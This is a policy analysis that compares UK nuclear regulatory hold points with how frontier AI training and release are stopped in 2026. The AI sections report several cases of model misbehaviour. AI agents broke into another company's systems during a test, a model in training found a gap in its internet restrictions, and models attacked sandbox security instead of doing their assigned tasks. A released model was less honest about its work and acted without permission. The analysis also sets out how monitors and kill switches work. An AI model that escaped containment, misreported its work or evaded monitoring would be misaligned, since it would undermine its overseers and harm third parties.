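- In May 2026, ONR rated the governance of commissioning green. The arrangements were generally effective, but inspectors wanted simpler processes and clearer routes for escalating decisions before the number of tests grows.
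- In June 2026, ONR gave a green rating to the company's control of design changes during installation and commissioning. The safety case under LC 21(7) will have to account for all of these changes.

The green ratings apply to arrangements that have not yet been used for a full testing programme. ONR said that NNB GenCo still had to demonstrate the governance arrangements further in practice.

The first reactor has yet to receive its main nuclear permissions. ONR describes the typical stages in its licensing guide and can control them in several ways under the licence conditions.

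| Stage | Control available to ONR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and hot testing without fuel | Specification and consent under LC 21(4), or a lighter form of control | Pre-commissioning safety report and test procedures |
| Fuel arrives on site | Consent under LC 4, if ONR specifies it | Pre-commissioning safety report, emergency arrangements and an updated security plan |
| First criticality | Specification and consent under LC 21(4) | Results from earlier stages and an updated safety case |
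| Normal operation | Consent under LC 21(8), if ONR notifies the licensee | Pre-operational safety report with the commissioning results |

ONR does not appear to have published an LC 21 specification for the site, so these are only the likely stages. ONR could combine some or add others, such as a hold point on fuel loading or at a particular power level. Its guide treats first criticality as the start of operation, although most of the power tests come afterwards. A consent under LC 21(4) would suit first criticality better than one under LC 21(8), because the safety case for normal operation needs the results of those later tests.

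ONR has never released a new civil power reactor for first criticality. The last one to reach that stage in the UK was Sizewell B, in 1995, when HSE was the regulator.

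## Do hold points catch problems, and what do they cost?

ONR has eventually given permission at every stage of Hinkley Point C that it chose to control and that has come up for decision. One possible explanation is that NNB GenCo prepares so thoroughly, partly because it knows ONR will look, that inspectors find little to refuse. Another is that ONR allows work it ought to stop.

Counting consents cannot show whether refusals are rare because licensees are careful or because inspectors miss faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a careful licensee's submissions are seriously faulty and inspectors catch 90% of those faults. ONR would refuse 1.8% of requests. If 20% of a careless licensee's submissions were seriously faulty and inspectors caught only 10% of those faults, ONR would refuse 2%. The chance of seeing no refusals in eight requests is about 86% in the first case and 85%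 in the second, but a serious fault gets through once in 500 requests in the first case and nearly once in five in the second.

More useful evidence comes from the changes licensees had to make before they got permission, and from cases where a regulator had to make an awkward decision.

### What changed before permission

ONR rarely issues formal refusals, partly because it can raise objections before the licensee makes a formal request, as it did over the technical galleries at Hinkley Point C. To outsiders, any resulting delay looks like a slip in the licensee's own schedule.

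The Sizewell C company applied for its site licence in 2020. In July 2022 ONR said publicly that the application had met almost all its requirements, but that it could not grant the licence until the company had settled its shareholders' agreement and its ownership of the land. ONR granted the licence in May 2024, after withholding it for almost two years over corporate and legal control of the site rather than engineering.

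Inspectors find more to object to in older plant. ONR's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025) that ONR had recently permitted the use of ageing docks at Devonport for submarine maintenance. He said that working with the licensee to bring them up to standard was "a challenging exercise".

ONR finds some problems without hold points. A routine inspection in 2024 found the gap between safety requirements and commissioning tests at Hinkley Point C. In *ONR's Response* (2025), its first submission to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, ONR also cited joint inspections with foreign regulators, which found significant shortfalls at high-risk suppliers and led to plans to correct them. A hold point gives ONR more leverage because the licensee cannot proceed while it disputes the finding.

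A published count of the green, amber and red ratings that ONR's specialists give to submissions would show how often a licensee's internal review let a weak case through, which the list of consents does not show.

### Flamanville 3: judging a vessel already in place

In France, the regulator had to judge a reactor vessel after contractors had put it in place. EDF began building Flamanville 3, an EPR like the reactors at Hinkley Point C, in December 2007. By then, AREVA's Creusot Forge works had forged the steel domes that close the top and bottom of the vessel. Contractors lowered the vessel into the reactor building in January 2014.

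A French order of December 2005 required manufacturers of nuclear pressure equipment to show that their process produced sound material throughout each forging. AREVA did not carry out the decisive tests for these domes until 2014, when it tested a similar dome made for another reactor. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, made the result public on 7 April 2015. Part of the tested dome contained about 0.30% carbon, against an expected maximum of 0.22%.

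Extra carbon makes steel less tough, so cracks spread more easily. Engineers measure toughness by breaking a notched sample with a swinging hammer and recording how much energy the sample absorbs. The French rules set a minimum of 60 joules. AREVA's samples absorbed between 36 and 64 joules, averaging 52.

EDF could still replace the lid, which operators remove at every refuelling, but replacing the bottom dome meant taking out the whole vessel, which welders were by then joining to the cooling circuit. AREVA cut up comparable domes and tested many more samples. In October 2017 ASN concluded that the steel was tough enough for the loads it would face, including in accidents, but required extra inspections throughout the reactor's life. EDF had not shown that it could carry out those inspections on the lid, so ASN allowed it to use the lid only until the end of 2024. ASN later moved that deadline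 to the reactor's first full inspection because start-up was delayed. Operators loaded the fuel in May 2024 with the original lid in place.

ASN gave a technical reason for treating the two domes differently, but the outcome also matches what EDF could feasibly replace. Because ASN ruled after the vessel was installed, nobody outside ASN can know whether it would have accepted the bottom dome if the vessel had still been in a store. A hold point on installation, with the toughness tests among its release conditions, would have required ASN to decide while a refusal was still practicable. At Hinkley Point C, ONR's hold point 2.2.11 required a similar decision before the vessel left its store.

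However, the hold point would have caught the anomaly only if its conditions had included the tests. A regulator relying on the manufacturing records would have missed it. Records can also be false. In 2016 AREVA disclosed irregularities in about 400 files at Creusot Forge, some of them decades old.

ASN was willing to stop EDF late in the project over another matter, the welds in the main steam pipes. EDF's safety case treated a break in these pipes as too unlikely to plan for, so the welds had to be exceptionally good, and some were not. EDF wanted to start the reactor and deal with them afterwards, but in June 2019 ASN told it to repair eight welds, where the pipes pass through the containment walls, before start-up. That October EDF raised its estimate of the construction cost by €1.5 billion, to €12.4 billion, and put back fuel loading to the end of 2022. So a regulator can hold up a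 project near its end until a problem is fixed, but an earlier check would probably have avoided the cost.

### Hunterston B: cracks above the limit

Hunterston B, on the west coast of Scotland, had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British type whose core is built from thousands of graphite bricks. Fuel and control rods slide in channels through the bricks, which cannot be replaced. Decades of radiation shrink and weaken the graphite, and late in a reactor's life cracks start at the slots that lock the bricks together. The main worry is that a severe earthquake could distort a badly cracked core and stop the control rods from going in.

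In March 2018 EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, the licensee, shut down Reactor 3 for a planned inspection. It estimated that about 370 bricks had cracked in this way, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. Cracks in Reactor 4 were still below the limit when the company shut it down for inspection in October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | The licensee shuts down Reactor 3 |
| October 2018 | It shuts down Reactor 4 |
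| August 2019 | ONR agrees to about four months of operation for Reactor 4 |
| August 2020 | ONR agrees to about six months for Reactor 3, and EDF announces that the station will close by January 2022 |
| September 2020 | ONR agrees to a further period for Reactor 4 |
| November 2021 | Reactor 3 shuts down for good |
| January 2022 | Reactor 4 shuts down for good |

The limit was in the company's own safety case, and its licence required it to operate within such limits, so ONR did not need to order the shutdown. To restart, the company had to justify a higher limit. ONR used a derived power to control the return to service, through agreements under the company's LC 22 arrangements.

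The company backed its new case with computer models of a distorted core and tests of a quarter-scale model on a shaking table at the University of Bristol. ONR's specialists examined whether the rods would still enter the core in a severe earthquake. They accepted the case, but only for short periods of operation, defined by how much energy the fuel had produced, after which the company had to inspect the graphite again. This limit was the main change the assessment made. Previously, the reactors could run for up to three years between major shutdowns. EDF then brought the station's closure forward by about a year.

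It is impossible to say whether the gate prevented an accident, because no earthquake strong enough to test the argument occurred. Such an earthquake is very unlikely in any one year. The gate did stop the licensee from running a reactor outside the conditions it had justified. Reactor 3 was idle for about two and a half years. At full output, it would have produced roughly 10 terawatt hours of electricity in that time.

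### Where the money goes

People who complain about the cost of regulatory permission may mean any of several different things.

One cost comes from waiting. A hold point delays a project only if nothing else is holding it up, and the three months that ONR advises licensees to allow can run alongside other work. When the wait delays the project, the main cost is usually finance, which grows with the amount already spent. Suppose a company pays 7% a year for its capital. If it has spent £1 billion by first concrete, a month's delay costs about £6 million. If it has spent £20 billion by the time it is ready to load fuel, the same delay costs about £117 million. As a rough check, the latest one-year slip at Hinkley Point C came with an extra €2.5 billion in costs, or about €200 million a month if delay explained all of it.

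This favours early hold points, because delay costs least then and later work has not yet made improvements impossible. A hold point before fuel loading costs far more, but the hazard it controls is real by then.

The licensee also pays for the evidence, the inspectors who read it, and any design changes that the safety standard requires. Stuart Crooks, who runs the Hinkley Point C project, told staff in January 2024 that adapting the EPR to British rules had taken 7,000 substantial design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. This is a developer's account of its own overrun, but even if every figure is right, most of this is the cost of meeting the safety standard. A company that obeyed the law would have had to make those changes without any hold point, although the hold point makes them harder to skip.

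### Fingleton's case against the system

The economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and considers regulation central to its relative decline. But he says the sector's safety record is excellent.

His chapters on nuclear safety do not propose abolishing hold points. He describes site licensing as "a stringent form of permissioning" and accepts that the high hazard warrants it. He complains that a project needs approvals from several bodies, any of which can halt it, while nobody has clear authority to settle disputes quickly. The documentation for these approvals often runs to tens of thousands of pages.

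He thinks safety cases no longer serve the licensee's staff as they should. Companies add technical detail to avoid awkward questions, and both they and the regulators hire consultants to cope with the volume. The staff who run the plant may be unable to find what they need in the safety case. If that is right, requiring more and more paperwork at a hold point could make a plant less safe.

Fingleton's most specific example of excessive caution is a radiation target. The Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for the public. The standard model of radiation risk assumes a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, even at very low doses. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv), a year, which ONR uses as its objective for people living near a site. The average person in Britain receives about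 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from nature and medicine, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

Defenders of the target reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that ONR also presents such objectives as modern standards, so licensees design to meet them. Under ONR's policy, a company must still reduce the risk further if that is reasonably practicable, so he says the ALARP principle works like a ratchet.

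His case studies vary in how much they bear on hold points:

- During the design assessment of a Japanese-American reactor, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some ONR inspectors objected to the height at which cranes would lift spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a different type of plant. One alternative was a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much time and money.
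- The same vendor added filters to the ventilation of two areas. By Fingleton's account the benefit was one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.
- At Winfrith in Dorset, a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of an approved plan for removing asbestos. The site operator needed another licence, which cost it 12 months and about £8.5 million without changing how anyone did the work.
- One licensee avoided modular manufacturing because it assumed that the regulator would object. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked.

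The last of these is the most revealing about hold points because it shows that good ideas can be lost without any refusal. A company that knows it must satisfy a regulator may drop one before anyone assesses it. In a contrasting example from Fingleton, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

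Fingleton did not reference the consultation responses or the material behind the case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, and readers cannot check the regulators' side of each case. None of these cases involves a construction consent under LC 19, and the Winfrith one concerns asbestos. He also blames government indecision, a shortage of experienced staff and weak commercial incentives, but he does not estimate how much of the cost each factor explains or how many days ONR's hold points added to Hinkley Point C.

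### ONR's reply and the critics

ONR accepted much of this. It told the taskforce that in the 1990s and 2000s both Sellafield and ONR had become too bureaucratic and at times too risk-averse. At Sellafield this raised costs and also made the site less safe, because the old ponds and silos become more dangerous the longer the waste stays in them. In 2014 ONR joined the site operator, government bodies and the Environment Agency in a group known as the G6, which looked for simpler solutions. ONR credits the group with bringing some of the work forward by decades.

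ONR described the production of safety cases in much the same terms as its critics, as a "cottage industry" in which some suppliers have an incentive to complicate things. It also conceded in its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) that licensees seldom challenge its decisions. An independent review of its culture, commissioned by ONR in 2023, had found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

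ONR disputed that its decisions are generally disproportionate. In its 2024 survey, 72% of stakeholders agreed that it acts proportionately, but this is modest support because the survey had only 150 responses, many presumably from organisations that ONR regulates. A stronger point is that assessing a design before construction keeps that work off the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. According to ONR, one of the biggest influences on how long the assessment takes is whether the vendor keeps changing the design.

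Some critics think Fingleton was too cautious. A commentator for Policy Exchange, a think tank, proposes a tribunal under a High Court judge that would use cost-benefit analysis to settle disputes between ONR and builders within weeks. Licensees could then challenge a refusal. But a judge who had spent only weeks on a case could overrule specialists who had followed it for years, on questions such as whether a control rod can pass through cracked graphite. The deadline would also favour whichever side had the simpler argument.

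Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* warns that regulatory reform may produce no new capacity unless finance, skills, supply chains and grid planning also improve. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers worry that reform could remove too much caution, given the potential consequences of a nuclear accident. They also point out that safety cases will still need enough detail to satisfy ONR, which limits how much they can be shortened.

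### What has changed since March 2026

Ministers replied in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) and set a deadline of the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. The parts most relevant to hold points have progressed at different speeds.

| Reform | Commitment in March 2026 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | ONR becomes the single contact on projects with several regulators | In operation without new legislation |
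| Shorter safety cases | Concise statements that licensees write and own | ONR has issued revised guidance |
| Safety Assessment Principles | New guidance published in December 2026 | Draft went to consultation until 18 September |
| Commission for Nuclear Regulation | New law to create it | Awaiting legislation |

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) names the Environment Agency and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator among ONR's partners in the lead regulator scheme. Six bodies now take part, ONR explained in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), and they have picked priority projects to coordinate. The lead regulator cannot override the others, so a project can still stall if one withholds its approval. ONR has also set up a forum of chief executives from industry,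 government and regulators to deal with behaviour that causes needless delay, World Nuclear News reported.

The planned Commission would be able to override them. In Fingleton's version, it would have five full-time members, chaired by the chief nuclear inspector, and would sign off major decisions. A developer could ask it to direct a regulator on how to handle a live application. The government described a narrower body that resolves matters on which regulators cannot agree. Under either version, it is unclear who would release a major construction hold point. Fingleton would leave ONR the daily decisions on existing installations, but that may not cover consent to pour the foundations of a new reactor.

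Two other reforms could change what a licensee has to show. Fingleton wanted to replace the "grossly disproportionate" test with a plain test of proportionality. The government has so far promised only to define the existing term in law. The difference matters most for the cheap early improvements that ONR's construction hold points protect. In the earlier example, the licensee had to widen the technical galleries even though the cost exceeded the benefit. Under a proportionality test, it could perhaps refuse, and ONR would have no grounds to hold up the concrete pour.

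The government also plans to let ONR take account of climate, economic growth and national security. ONR cannot currently consider the emissions from gas-fired power stations that run while a reactor waits. On Fingleton's figure of 400,000 tonnes of carbon for each terawatt hour, a month's delay to one Hinkley Point C reactor means about 400,000 tonnes, and the idle years of Hunterston B's Reactor 3 as much as four million. Law firm CMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system* notes that the taskforce had already found such indirect costs missing from current decisions. Including them would make the calculation more accurate, but it would also bring ministers' priorities into decisions whose independence Finnerty told peers was a "red line".

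The time and money the reforms will save are unknown. In March HM Treasury asked each regulator and company to estimate both. World Nuclear News's report of the September replies from ONR and the Environment Agency describes new structures and guidance but gives no totals. The Environment Agency also said it would need enough nuclear specialists to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work. In June, Finnerty spoke of a "real urgency" to give developers more certainty, according to S&P Global's *'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026).

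ONR aims to decide on reactor designs within two years and on site licences within one, provided that applicants submit good evidence on mature designs. UA.News' *United Kingdom plans to update nuclear rules by 2027* says a design decision now takes three to four years. It also cites a count by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, that only 10 of the 47 recommendations were in place by September. UA.News got that count from another outlet, and several of the remaining recommendations need an Act of Parliament, so it is weak evidence of whether ONR is delaying.

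### Vogtle 3: criteria agreed in advance

The United States has tried another way of controlling the same risk. Its older system gave a company a construction permit first and an operating licence later, so the company could finish a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to run it. Under the newer combined licence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorises construction and operation together. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses with an acceptance criterion for each, for example that a pump must deliver at least a stated flow. The company shows that it has met each criterion, NRC inspectors check a sample, and the company may not load fuel until the NRC has found that the criteria are met.

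Vogtle 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process. The NRC issued the licence in February 2012. The plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, eventually had 398 criteria to satisfy, and the NRC found on 3 August 2022 that they had been met. Fuel loading began that October, and the reactor entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023, about seven years late. Vogtle 3 and its twin together cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

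The developer benefits from knowing at the start what it will have to prove. An inspector cannot ask for a 230-metre ramp after the foundations are in. ONR's consents give developers less certainty, because the inspector decides at each stage whether the evidence is adequate, and standards may have changed in the meantime.

Fixed criteria make it harder to change a design during construction. In 2012 contractors at Vogtle laid steel reinforcing bars for the reactor's foundation in a pattern that departed from the licensed design. The company needed a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete, which it did in March 2013. It eventually needed well over 100 amendments as construction exposed details the design had not settled. Under LC 20, a British licensee can often make a similar change through its own arrangements and finish the justification later. Fixed criteria suit a finished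 design best, and Hinkley Point C's design was still changing when ONR allowed the concrete pour.

Agreeing the criteria in advance also did not ensure that builders met them. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that contractors had failed to keep some safety-related cables properly separated, so one fire or fault might have disabled two systems meant to back each other up. As with the commissioning gap at Hinkley Point C, an inspection during construction found the problem, and the company had to redo the work before it could load fuel.

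Comparing Vogtle 3 with Hinkley Point C is a crude test of whether British hold points cause delay. Vogtle 3 took a little over ten years from its first nuclear concrete to commercial operation. Hinkley Point C's first reactor will have taken more than eleven years from the consent for the nuclear island concrete if it starts generating in 2030. Both were the first new reactors to start construction in their countries for decades, and both had inexperienced workforces and immature supply chains. A gap of a year or so, under systems that place the regulator's decisions so differently, suggests that most of the time went on building.

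## Who can stop AI training or release today?

No regulator in the United Kingdom, the European Union or the United States can hold a frontier AI model at a stage of training or release until the regulator consents, as ONR held the Hinkley Point C reactor vessel in its store. Companies must report some information to public authorities, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model already on the market. But in the known cases where frontier training stopped in 2026, the developers decided when to stop and when to resume.

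### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times between July and September 2026. In July it paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring, as it described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

The larger pauses followed a security incident that month, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its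 largest planned run on hold because it first wanted to do smaller-scale training and tests, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

The other reason for slowing down was a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It slowed the model's development. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*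 (2026) that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, whereas a nuclear licensee in the same position would have had to ask for permission.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after it had described the evidence it was waiting for. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had done so because new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. It published test results for Astra in the same post, but did not explain which results had led it to restart the run or who had approved the decision. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

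The next pause came within a month. In September a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused certain training, testing and other use of its most capable models that involved tools.

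That pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet (the Russian outlet The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). OpenAI has since made training without live internet access its general practice for frontier models.

### Making a stop take effect

The September delay exposed a weakness in the rules OpenAI had announced in August, which relied on people agreeing that a stop was due and then carrying it out. When an alert indicated a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert fell under this rule, staff took about five times as long as they should have.

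*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Each research job gets an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, which then refuses all further requests. The job can keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds after the instruction, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests.

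The check runs outside the job's own code, so a badly written experiment cannot skip a shutdown instruction. If Control Room itself fails, the system denies every request until it recovers. This rule already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. The company also looks for models running outside the system, because Control Room cannot stop a job that never sends it a request.

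Control Room makes a company's decision to stop effective, but someone still has to make that decision.

### One release approved and another withheld

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and released the model, limiting the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers.

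Some of the evidence was public. On tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests that deliberately gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol took that chance in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI did not give the number of attempts in that post, and how much a score of zero shows depends heavily on that number. Zero failures in 100 independent trials, for example, would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an agent that runs thousands of such tasks could misbehave often. The traps also measured only behaviour that the testers had thought of, on tasks based on the July incident.

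OpenAI dropped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at its own release gate in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

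This is better evidence of a working stop than any of the pauses, because the company gave up a finished product. But a model that misleads its users about its work is also a poor product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A company-run stop is tested when a model is commercially attractive and the only objection is safety. OpenAI's earlier record on that is worse. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) that, months before the July incident, two employees warned top executives about security around the company's tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to meet the release dates.

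Formally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including a power to halt releases. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it explained the August pause and restart. Other developers have similar internal bodies. The comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's provision for its safety councils to approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

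### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI published guidelines for a more formal gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI took the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but called it an "aspirational north star". It doubted that a case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can work out in advance.

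The documentation first covers how the run will shape the model's behaviour. A faulty scoring procedure can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Under the guidelines, AI agents and human reviewers look for faulty tasks in the training data, and staff adjust the scoring to penalise cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, and sets thresholds for blocking the run. Automated graders have no access to the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

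The next part of the case concerns containment. Staff must secure the sandbox and the research computers that host it, then repeatedly use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack them. They do the same for every service the model can reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that records of what the agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

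The guidelines require monitoring sensitive enough to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a time limit for responding to priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The automatic pause alone would not have solved the September problem, because a reviewer acknowledged that alert and the confusion came afterwards.

The fullest account of the approval process comes from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, where 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, set it out:

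1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
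5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company considers this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's committee, can see the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check its claims. After a serious incident, researchers rerun parts of the training with elements removed or changed to find the cause. OpenAI would then publish the findings and tell affected third parties as soon as possible.

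Parts of OpenAI's process go further than nuclear practice. Any one of its senior reviewers can stop a run, whereas one specialist's unfavourable rating at Hinkley Point C does not automatically block a consent. Because OpenAI requires a written dissent, someone must also argue against the safety case before it is approved, much as NNB GenCo's internal regulator does. But in the nuclear process, ONR then makes its own assessment and publishes its reasons. At OpenAI, everyone with a veto works for the company, which loses time if the run stops. The guidelines provide for publishing the results of incident investigations, while the safety case goes to internal bodies and auditors.

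The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, and OpenAI said they do not cover internal deployment or release. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. By November, however, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case, and Control Room blocked jobs that it had recorded as stopped. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also announced that a model needs one safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. These are stop points in the full sense, but OpenAI itself releases all of them. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so its involvement seems to be optional.

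thezvi welcomed the list but wanted the board and some technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power does not rest with one layer of management. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. He doubted that completing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

A few days after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns and would weaken accountability to outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot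 judge the dispute from the public statements, but it matters here because a dissent report is only useful if its author feels free to be blunt.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its voluntary delay

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that a careful developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one.

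The policy now relies more on published plans and regular risk reports. These can inform outsiders about a danger, but they do not commit Anthropic to stop because of it.

Anthropic has still stopped some work since then. It wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outside parties. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, no particular incident had prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

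He called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore accepted the kind of competitive setback that it had refused to commit to in February. But nobody outside the company can hold it to the delay, and the company can end the delay once it is satisfied. If a rival released a much stronger model in December, Anthropic could start training the next day without breaking any public rule.

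OpenAI has the same difficulty with competitors. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability limits on the day Amodei announced his delay, but did not say how anyone would enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

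### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with them, according to its statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. By November Anthropic had let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine its internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

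That finding illustrates the value of such access, since a regulator would want to know a company's internal pace and outside critics could not have measured it. However, the evaluators only assess and do not give permission to proceed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps. According to the Associated Press, these principles include mandatory testing, embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and a power to block models that cross capability thresholds without better safeguards. His proposal implies that this power does not yet exist.

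### What the law makes developers report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

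The last of these duties is unusual because most AI law applies only once a model is released. It gives the state some information about models that no customer has used. But nothing in the act requires a developer to wait for a response before continuing.

The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. A notification can therefore arrive before training ends, but it does not suspend the run. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

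Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The model report is due by the time the model reaches the market, so the AI Office may have no time to read it first. The code requires the signatory to decide for itself whether the risks are acceptable before it continues development or release, using criteria it wrote in its own framework.

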